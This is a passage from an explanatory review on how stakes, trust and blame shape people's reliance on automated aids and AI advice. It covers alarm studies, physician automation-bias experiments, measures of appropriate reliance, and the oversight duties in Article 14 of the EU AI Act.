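With a = 1, she should respond at L = 2 only if she thinks the warning is more likely true than false. The break-even probability falls to 10% at L = 10 and 0.1% at L = 1,000, so higher stakes raise compliance. Differences in trust again affect who responds only at intermediate stakes. If people's beliefs that the warning is true range from 0.2 to 0.9, nobody responds at L = 1, some people respond at L = 2, and everyone responds at L = 10.

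When the warning is silent, the pilot must decide whether to look for ice anyway, so the checking rule applies. Higher stakes should make her answer more warnings and also look for ice more often during silences. Her compliance then rises and her reliance, in the alarm sense of trusting the silence, falls, although her opinion of the warning system hasn't changed. If one experimenter measured only compliance and another only reliance, they could report opposite effects of risk.

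A change in the probability of a bad outcome can have the same two effects as a change in its severity. In the chemical plant experiment, Wiczorek and Manzey gave all five groups an alarm that caught 80% of the faulty containers and went off for 40% of the good ones. The share of containers that were faulty ranged from 5% to 80% across the groups. About 10% of alarms were true at the lowest fault rate and about 90% at the highest. By the same arithmetic, containers that didn't set off the alarm were good about 98% of the time at the lowest rate but only 43% at the highest. With the same alarm, operators in a more dangerous plant would therefore have more reason to respond when it sounds and less reason to relax when it is silent.

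Outside the laboratory, designers may also make an alarm more sensitive when more is at stake. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) weighs how bad a missed collision is against how bad a false alarm is, and mentions a ratio of 10 to 1 as an example. With this ratio, a car should sound the alarm when 10P exceeds 1 − P, where P is the chance of a collision. This means P must be above 1 in 11. When P is exactly at this threshold, 10 out of 11 alarms will be false. Higher stakes would then increase L but lower q, so compliance could rise or fall.

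People may not comply with a warning even when their lives are at stake. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) models an authority that warns of a threat and people who decide whether to leave. A worked example sets the losses near the value of a statistical life, which economists use to weigh safety measures. The model predicts that everyone complies if the authority detects threats accurately enough. At an accuracy of 0.8, it no longer predicts full compliance, because the authority can't be confident enough that a threat is real. The figures are hypothetical and don't describe a specific type of evacuation, but they illustrate how inaccurate detection can offset very large potential losses.

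### When the choice is between the aid and one's own judgement

Sometimes a person can't check the aid or take a precaution, and must choose between the aid's answer and her own. Let p be the probability that the aid is right and s the probability that she would be right by herself. If a mistake costs L either way, she expects to lose (1 − p)L with the aid and (1 − s)L without it. L cancels out when she compares the two, so she should choose whichever seems more accurate. In this case, the stakes should affect neither how often people rely on the aid nor how closely reliance follows trust.

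This changes if following the aid saves effort worth e. A person should then use her own judgement only when (s − p)L exceeds e. If she expects to be right 80% of the time and the aid 70%, following it loses her 0.1L on average. With e = 1, she should follow the aid at L = 5 and overrule it at L = 20. People can ignore their opinion of the aid for the sake of convenience only when stakes are low. The link between trust and reliance should therefore strengthen as stakes rise and then stay strong, rather than weaken again as it does under the checking rule.

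The study with the made-up disease comes closest to this situation. If participants had followed the rule, they would have relied on the AI equally at low and high stakes, or slightly less at high stakes if copying saved effort. Instead, they copied more of its mistakes when the stakes were high. Either that result was due to chance or the rule leaves something out.

Other evidence suggests that people follow this rule poorly. Wiczorek and colleagues had students search blurred images for a digit, sometimes with the help of coloured lights. Students gained 10 points for each right answer and lost 10 for each wrong one, so a mistake carried the same penalty whether it came from the light or the student. The researchers measured how well students told targets from non-targets on a scale (d′) where 0 means guessing. Students whose lights were 95% correct for one colour and 90% for the other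 scored 0.88 and 1.18 in the two blocks without lights, and 2.05 and 2.39 in the two blocks with them. They would have scored about 3.03 if they had ignored the images and followed the lights. Wiczorek and colleagues interpret this as too little trust in the lights, but too much faith in one's own eyes would produce the same scores.

### Whether the alarm and driving results fit one curve

Trust helped to explain responses to an alarm only among people under threat, whereas fog weakened the relation between trust and watching the road. Both results could fit the curve from the checking rule, where the correlation rises from 0.65 at L = 3 to 0.87 at L = 5, then falls to 0.27 at L = 50. The threat of a longer session might have raised the stakes from low to moderate, and the fog might have raised them from moderate to high.

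This explanation is hard to believe without more evidence. Drivers faced the same penalty for a collision in fog as in clear weather, so if fog raised the risk they perceived, it must have made a collision seem more likely or more frightening. The explanation also requires drivers to start in the middle of the curve. For that, the possible loss of bonus money on a clear road would already have to matter about as much to them, relative to the effort of looking up, as the threat of unpaid time did to the people answering alarms.

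Nobody has measured the two risks on a common scale. The 2020 experiment confirmed that the threat of a longer session raised perceived risk, but Petersen and colleagues did not report perceived risk ratings for the foggy drives. Using identical questionnaires wouldn't fully solve the problem. Petersen and colleagues describe research that compared trust ratings with perceived risk ratings, but a trust rating of 4 and a risk rating of 3 measure different things, and neither accounts for the time and effort of checking the automation.

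Fog also made looking less useful. If drivers in clear weather were at L = 10 and a look caught every error, the correlation would be 0.73. If a look in fog caught only 30% of errors, the effective stakes would drop to L = 3 and the correlation would fall to 0.65. If visibility were slightly worse, everyone would stop looking and belief would predict nothing. Fog may therefore have weakened the link by moving drivers towards the low end of the curve instead of the high end. Average monitoring would again distinguish these two explanations.

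The alarm results are further complicated because they cover both answering alarms and checking during silences. These behaviours follow different rules and have different downsides, so a point that is low for one may be moderate for the other.

A proper test would use one task, one behaviour and at least three levels of stakes. With two levels, researchers can find a stronger link, a weaker link or almost no change, all from the same curve: the correlation goes from 0.65 to 0.87 between L = 3 and L = 5, but only to 0.73 between L = 3 and L = 10. Participants could rate their trust first and then learn that an uncaught error would cost them 5 cents, 1 dollar or 50 dollars, while a check always took 20 seconds. Asking them how much they would pay to skip a check would put c and L in the same unit. In the regression, the slope of trust would be

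b1 + b4K + b5K²

where K is the level of stakes. The hypothesis requires a negative b5 and a steepest slope somewhere between the lowest and highest stakes.

No case in the table tests this. Lyons and Stokes used three levels of danger but did not measure trust, and the experiments that reported results on the link between trust and reliance compared only two levels.

### Acting on the odds without trust

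The checking and alarm rules draw heavily on Meyer's account, in which people respond to a warning according to its expected value. Wiczorek and Manzey used that account to explain why trust added so little to perceived reliability in their plant. Meyer's account and the middling-stakes hypothesis differ on what trust does. If trust shapes a person's beliefs about the aid's accuracy, trust ratings should show the curve. If people take those beliefs directly from the aid's record, a trust rating is a by-product and will predict little at any level of stakes once researchers control for perceived accuracy.

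An experiment could separate the two by changing trust without changing the record. Everyone would see the same aid succeed and fail equally often, but half would read that its makers designed it to protect users, and half that they designed it to cut costs. If behaviour follows only the record and the payoffs, the two groups should check equally often. If trust shapes beliefs, they should differ at middling stakes and behave alike at the extremes. (This tests only the normative part of Meyer's framework, which also includes features of the task and of the operator.)

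People don't always follow the odds. In an experiment described in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looked for signals on a display with help from a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to invalid ones until the end of the experiment. They found invalid warnings especially hard to ignore when the indicator was part of the display they were judging. Neither Meyer's account nor the alarm rule predicts that people would keep responding to uninformative warnings to their own detriment.

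Research on trust between people suggests that they may focus on the stakes and neglect their beliefs about the odds. In a trust game, one player decides whether to hand money to another, who can share the proceeds or keep them. Evans and Krueger (2014), in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, found that the first players concentrated on what they themselves could win or lose (L in the checking rule). They gave too little weight to how tempting it would be for the other player to keep the money, which should affect the odds of a loss (p). People who did the same with an automated aid would check it more at high stakes whatever they believed about it, and their trust would predict little about their reliance even at moderate stakes.

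Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, found that expectations had more effect when players received them as objective probabilities, particularly precise ones. Researchers could also test this with automation by telling some participants that an aid is right "90% of the time" and others that it is right "85% to 95% of the time". If both groups believe on average that the aid is 90% accurate, the checking rule predicts the same behaviour from both. If people neglect vague expectations, the second group should respond more to the stakes and less to the aid's accuracy. However, the findings may not carry over to automation, because an aid, unlike a person, is not tempted to keep someone else's money.

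### Fear and blame

The rules assume that people in danger can still weigh their options. But stress may narrow attention to whatever is most obvious, which is one explanation for why everyone in the smoke-filled corridor followed the robot. This explanation does not fit the virtual ramp, where danger led people to check more, but they were under no time pressure.

Researchers could use the virtual ramp to separate the effect of fear from the effect of stakes. Participants would work at 70 metres on a ramp that cannot break, and the researchers would tell them this and demonstrate it. The view would still be frightening, but a wrong diagnosis would no longer lead to a fall. According to the checking rule, participants should check no more than they would near the ground. If fear changes how people search for information, their checking should still differ between the two heights.

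Blame could explain why higher stakes sometimes raise reliance, contrary to the rules. A doctor who wrongly overrules an AI may be blamed more than one who wrongly follows it. Suppose she expects to be right 80% of the time and the AI to be right 75%. With a loss of L = 10 per mistake, she expects to lose 2 by using her own judgement and 2.5 by following the AI, so she overrules it. If blame adds 5 to the loss when she wrongly overrules the AI, her expected loss from using her own judgement rises to 0.2 × 15 = 3, so she follows the AI.

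Higher stakes raise her reliance on the AI only if blame grows faster than the loss. If the blame stays at 5 while L rises to 100, her expected loss, including blame, is 21 if she uses her own judgement and 25 if she follows the AI, so she goes back to overruling it. If blame grows in proportion to the loss, L again has no effect on her choice. Blame could grow faster than the loss, since a small mistake may go unnoticed while a death leads to an inquiry. In other workplaces, people may be blamed for letting a machine decide, and by the same reasoning they would then rely on it less.

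To test whether blame explains the increase in reliance, researchers could tell half the participants that a supervisor will review every decision alongside the aid's advice, and keep the other half's decisions anonymous. If blame is the explanation, reliance should rise with the stakes mainly in the group under review. If the rules are complete, the two groups should behave alike.

### Small samples, narrow ranges and different measures

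Some of the disagreement over the link between trust and reliance may come from chance. If the true correlation between them were 0.3 whatever the risk, an experiment with 44 people at each of two risk levels, like the alarm experiment, would have only about a 50% chance of finding a significant correlation in each group. About a quarter of such experiments would therefore appear to show that trust matters only under high risk, and another quarter that it matters only under low risk, although risk made no difference. With 200 people in each group, both correlations would almost always be significant. If the rules are right, larger samples should instead make the differences between levels of stakes clearer.

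A narrow range of trust can also make the link between trust and reliance look weak. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.5 in one condition. If trust ratings vary only half as much in a second condition, but each point of trust still adds the same amount of reliance, the correlation falls to 0.28. This could happen when an aid never fails and nearly everyone comes to trust it. To rule this out, researchers should compare slopes as well as correlations. The slope would stay the same in this example, whereas the checking rule predicts that it changes even if the spread of trust doesn't.

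Even that comparison depends on the scale. Real people near the threshold of the checking rule will sometimes check and sometimes not. A simple way to model this is to set the log odds of relying equal to c − (1 − p)L. With c = 1, a sceptic who believes the aid is 70% accurate and a truster who believes it is 95% accurate would behave as follows.

| Stakes (L) | Sceptic relies | Truster relies | Difference | Truster's odds divided by sceptic's |
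|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 71% | 11 points | 1.6 |
| 10 | 12% | 62% | 50 points | 12 |
| 50 | Under 0.001% | 18% | 18 points | About 270,000 |

As stakes rise, the effect of trust on reliance peaks at moderate stakes if it is measured in percentage points, but keeps growing if it is measured in odds. A researcher who compares percentages would conclude that very high stakes weaken the link between trust and reliance, while one who fits a logistic regression to the same data would conclude that they strengthen it, and each would be right on their own scale. The claim that trust matters most at moderate stakes is about percentages, which are needed to predict how many people will check the automation.

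Finally, the experiments count very different things as reliance: pressing a button, watching a screen, copying a wrong answer, or saying one would feel comfortable following advice. Most of them also had no condition without an aid, so they can't show whether participants followed the aid or did what they would have done anyway. Wiczorek and colleagues avoided this problem by including blocks without lights. If differences in measurement explain the conflicting results, then when several behaviours are measured in the same people, the same increase in stakes should strengthen the link between trust and reliance for one behaviour and weaken it for another. The rules also allow this result when the behaviours take different amounts of time or money. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to make each behaviour take the same time and money. Under the rules, the conflict between,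 say, two ways of checking the same aid should then disappear.

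## Calibrating reliance on AI in high-stakes decisions

A doctor can know that an AI system is right 80% of the time without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Her trust is calibrated because her belief matches the system's accuracy, but her reliance is appropriate only if she follows the right advice and rejects the wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that researchers often equate it with appropriate trust.

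### Two rates for two kinds of mistake

Many researchers now measure appropriate reliance with two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Both require people to answer alone, then see the AI's advice and give a final answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to the right answer when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%.

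Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly, and an AI diagnoses 80 of them correctly.

| Doctor alone | AI | Cases | What the doctor does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Adopts the advice in 14 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer in 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Stays wrong | 0 |

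The doctor's relative AI reliance is 14/20, or 70%, and her relative self-reliance is 6/10, or 60%. She makes 80 correct diagnoses. If she had copied the AI every time, the rates would have been 100% and 0%, but she would still have made 80 correct diagnoses, so accuracy alone can't show whether a doctor weighs the AI's advice or copies it.

The example also shows why calibrated trust isn't enough. If the doctor knows that she is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and can't tell good advice from bad, her best policy is to copy every answer the AI gives. She would then have a relative self-reliance of zero, even though her trust is perfectly accurate. To raise both rates at once, she needs information about the case at hand, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't contain.

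In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI's answer with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after seeing the AI's answers. They switched to the AI's answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64.3%) where it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases (64.6%) where they had been right and it was wrong. Based on the published counts, copying every AI answer would have made them right about 87.5% of the time.

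Both rates count final answers, so a physician who carefully checks right advice before adopting it scores the same as one who copies it without checking. They also exclude cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice are both right or both wrong. In the skin study, physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, but only 17 of these changes followed wrong advice. The other six apparently came after the AI had agreed with the physician's first answer.

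### Checking more and rejecting more

The checking rule implies that a person has good reason to check an AI more when stakes are high, even if her trust in it is accurate, because a missed mistake would do more harm. An observer might mistake the extra checking for distrust and try to raise her trust when it is already accurate.

Rejecting advice is different, because it does nothing to reveal which advice is wrong. Suppose that a serious disease makes the doctor in the example more stubborn, so that she adopts only 8 of the 20 good suggestions but keeps her own answer in 9 of the 10 cases where the AI is wrong. Her relative self-reliance rises from 60% to 90%, but she is now right about 77 patients instead of 80. If every mistake costs 1 unit, her stubbornness costs 3 units, and if every mistake costs 100, it costs 300. (The sum changes if some mistakes are worse than others. Rejecting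 an AI's reassurance may be sensible when a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary scan.)

Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice both do more harm when the danger is greater. An intervention that only reduces reliance may prevent some harm from wrong advice but cause more by making people ignore right advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that researchers have to look at both kinds of mistake.

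### When correcting trust leaves reliance unchanged

Training that corrects people's trust in an AI can change their reliance on it only to the extent that trust affects reliance. In the earlier invented regression, each additional point of trust was associated with 2 more percentage points of reliance under low risk and 8 more under high risk. If those slopes were causal, training that lowered excessive trust by 2 points would reduce reliance by 4 percentage points under low risk and 16 under high risk. If the slope were zero, the training would make trust ratings more accurate without changing reliance.

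*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) shows how far people's behaviour can differ from their beliefs. Vicente and Matute asked 175 students to imagine that they were clinicians and to classify 60 tissue samples as diseased or healthy according to which colour of cell was more common. A simulated AI labelled each sample. It labelled 50 correctly and mislabelled the ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Beforehand, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy.

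| What students read | AI errors they estimated afterwards | Samples they got wrong when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 27.3% | 13% |
| 80% correct | 35.0% | 20% |
| Nothing | 22.3% | 29% |

The true error rate was 16.7%, so the students who had read nothing gave the most accurate estimate. But they also followed wrong advice most often. Knowing roughly how often the AI failed didn't help them notice that all of its failures involved one type of sample.

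However, students who said they trusted AI in healthcare more also followed more of the wrong advice (a correlation of 0.37). They rated their trust after the task, so the correlation can't establish that trust came first, and it leaves most of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Fike and colleagues recommend judging AI systems by whether people's reliance on them matches their performance, but none of the six studies they reviewed had formally analysed calibration.

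### Answering before seeing the advice

One way to influence behaviour directly is to hide the AI's answer until people have committed to their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study led by the department's Orson Xu in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. People deferred to the AI more if they saw its recommendation first. Among physicians, deference was particularly strong when they saw the AI's written explanation first. The account gives no figures for the effect of order.

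Answering first doesn't solve the problem, since all the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues did so and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers. The effect of answering first on average accuracy is also uncertain. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, both as a first and as a second opinion. But average accuracy mostly reflects cases in which the AI is right, so the two orders could produce similar averages even if one made people much less likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

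The main drawback of requiring doctors to work through every case before seeing the AI's advice is that they cannot use the AI to shorten that work. AI help can also add time. In another trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice is hard to evaluate as an intervention, because the usual way of measuring appropriate reliance already requires it. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered first because the measure's two rates depend on knowing their first answer. They therefore already had whatever protection an independent judgement gives. Over-reliance may be worse than these studies suggest in workplaces where the AI's answer appears straight away.

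### Making advice easier to check

Source citations are supposed to make AI answers easier to verify. In the skin study, physicians had to rate whether each cited passage supported the AI's answer, and the software highlighted relevant sentences to save reading time. Chanda and colleagues estimated 20 to 30 minutes for the whole session, or less than two minutes per question, including both answers and the ratings.

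This check missed many of the AI's mistakes. In the 48 cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians found no citation supporting the AI's answer in 25 (52%), and kept their own answer in 23 of those. In the other 23 cases, they thought at least one citation supported the AI's answer, and kept their own in only 8. The check also led physicians to doubt some correct advice. In the 171 cases where the AI was right and the physician was wrong, physicians found no supporting citation in 50 (29%), and adopted the AI's answer in only 17 of those.

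Looking at the citations took little effort but caught only about half of the errors. A weak check can be worse than none if people treat it as thorough, and Chanda and colleagues suspect that citations on the right topic made wrong answers look proven. Their study cannot confirm this because it had no group without citations, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously. The figures for wrong advice are also imprecise. With a supportive citation, the 95% interval for relative self-reliance runs from 17% to 53%.

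Other designs require more effort. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept advice, for instance by making them wait for it. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance. But results across all interventions were mixed. Seven studies reported a positive influence, five a negative one and six no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited laypeople, many of them for tasks outside their expertise, so the results may not apply to surgeons or judges.

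### Displayed uncertainty, warnings and accountability

Showing an AI's confidence in each answer could provide the case-by-case information that overall accuracy lacks. In the example of 100 patients, suppose the AI marks 25 answers as uncertain, including 15 of its 20 wrong ones. The doctor could copy the other 75 answers, 70 of which are right, and decide the marked cases herself. If she is no better or worse at marked cases than at unmarked ones of the same kind, she would get about 15 of the 25 right, for a total of about 85 correct diagnoses instead of 80.

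Showing AI uncertainty can help calibrate reliance only if the AI is uncertain mostly when it is wrong and people act on the display. Raees and Papangelis classify showing uncertainty as having had no effect on appropriate reliance. They base this on a single study, so the result may reflect flaws in that study's display as much as flaws in the approach. If a display marks too many right answers as uncertain, it will also reduce accuracy by leading people to reject them.

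Warnings take only a few seconds to read, and Vicente and Matute found that they helped. In a second experiment with 198 people, some participants read that AI systems can be biased and make wrong recommendations. When the AI was wrong, these participants made mistakes on about 17% of samples, compared with about 30% for the others. In a third experiment with 243 people, those who had read the warning still made more mistakes than people who worked without an AI.

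The first experiment gives weaker support to Vicente and Matute's conclusion that information about errors works better than information about accuracy. Students who read "20% wrong" made fewer mistakes than students who read "80% correct", but the difference between the two groups was far from significant. The warnings didn't noticeably reduce accuracy when the AI was right, but this was not a demanding test, because the cell colours made most samples easy to classify and people had little reason to reject correct advice. In a harder task, the same warning might make them reject more of it.

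These warnings were about the chance of an error rather than its consequences. The researchers also varied whether the AI missed sick patients or diagnosed disease in healthy ones. They expected people to resist the first type of error more because missing a disease seems worse, but found no significant difference in the second or third experiment. In Johnson's study of a made-up disease, people warned that it was life-threatening copied more of the AI's mistakes. Neither result suggests that reminding people of the consequences dependably reduces over-reliance.

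Most of the evidence on accountability is older. *Check the box!*, an article on AI in personnel selection, describes flight simulations in which making people responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence. In another simulation, crews of two or more were as prone to the bias as individuals, but people who had learnt about the bias and been told to verify the system did better than a control group. Accountability can also have the opposite effect when doctors face more blame for overruling the AI than for following it.

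None of these recent experiments compared an intervention at two levels of stakes, although its effect may depend on them. Suppose someone believes that an AI is right 90% of the time. If a check costs 10 units, then under the checking rule she should check when a mistake would cost more than 100. If better software reduces the cost of a check to 1 unit, that threshold falls to 10. The software would therefore change her behaviour only at stakes between 10 and 100. An experiment with stakes outside that range would find no benefit, and a hospital that relied on a benefit found within that range might see no improvement in its most dangerous cases.

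### Whether real stakes protect professionals

Researchers have tested fairly often whether expertise changes how carefully people treat an AI's advice, but they have hardly tested whether real consequences do. Both might make doctors more careful than the students in most experiments, because doctors know more and their mistakes can kill patients.

Concern about how professionals rely on automation predates current AI. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the evidence with a focus on healthcare and found that decision aids generally improved performance, but that researchers often overlooked the new errors these aids introduced. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency to situations in which other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Those situations are more typical of a busy ward than of a quiet laboratory.

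*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more recent experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions right to establish the system's credibility, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
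|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost nearly half of its accuracy. The early run of correct suggestions may have contributed to the loss, since people on the virtual ramp also checked an aid less as it kept succeeding.

Training has not removed the problem either. In summer 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and all could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average accuracy of 73.3% for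 this group and 84.9% for the other; after adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points.

Other results are more encouraging for experienced clinicians. In the study led by Xu, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while laypeople's fell by about 21%. Similarly, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports that wrong AI feedback lowered radiography students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for all participants.

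Appropriate reliance requires telling right advice from wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), a study of ear infections, provides some evidence that experienced physicians are better at this, rather than just more stubborn. Its index of automation bias, where values above 1 mean that the AI misled people, fell from 1.4 among medical students to 0.9 among physicians with at least 11 years of experience. A second index, of how much people clung to their own wrong diagnoses, also fell, from 1.1 to 0.68.

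When an AI is very accurate, its errors may do little damage on average because they are rare, but they may still be hard for users to catch. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists were harmed by adopting wrong AI output in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). But the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 observations, so harm occurred in about 10% of those.

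These experiments show that expertise gives partial protection, but they can't show whether real stakes add to it. The physicians in Pakistan and in the skin study answered written cases, and the mammogram and ear-infection studies used invented AI advice, so wrong answers harmed no patients. Doctors treating real patients may be more careful, but they may also be more tired, rushed and worried about blame. Researchers can't ethically test this by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice about patients awaiting treatment.

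A safer test would mix old scans, some with wrong AI advice, into a radiology department's daily work, after telling staff that some cases each month would be tests. The patients would already have been diagnosed and treated, so the wrong advice could not harm them. The same radiologists would also read similar scans in sessions openly labelled as tests. If real stakes protect against over-reliance, the radiologists should resist wrong advice more often during daily work, when they think a patient may be waiting for the result.

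Even seeing the consequences may not be enough to correct over-reliance. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), participants received an AI's classifications and then saw how patients fared with or without treatment. Physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. However, these patients were imaginary too, and the researchers had not said whether the AI was validated or experimental, so participants may have assumed it was well tested.

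### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. The Act describes this bias as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output.

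The duty concerns awareness, and the article sets no minimum rate at which users must catch wrong advice. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate human supervision. Their results and those of the trial in Pakistan, whose physicians had trained in evaluating AI output, suggest that awareness helps but is not sufficient. A provider could comply by explaining automation bias clearly, even if users then continued to follow most of the system's mistakes. Measuring both reliance rates before a system goes on sale would show whether the explanation had worked.

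Article 14 does require verification for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which can, for example, identify people at a distance by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Having them confirm it separately may be important, because crews who decided together in the flight simulator did no better than individuals.

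High-risk duties such as these were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including many medical devices.
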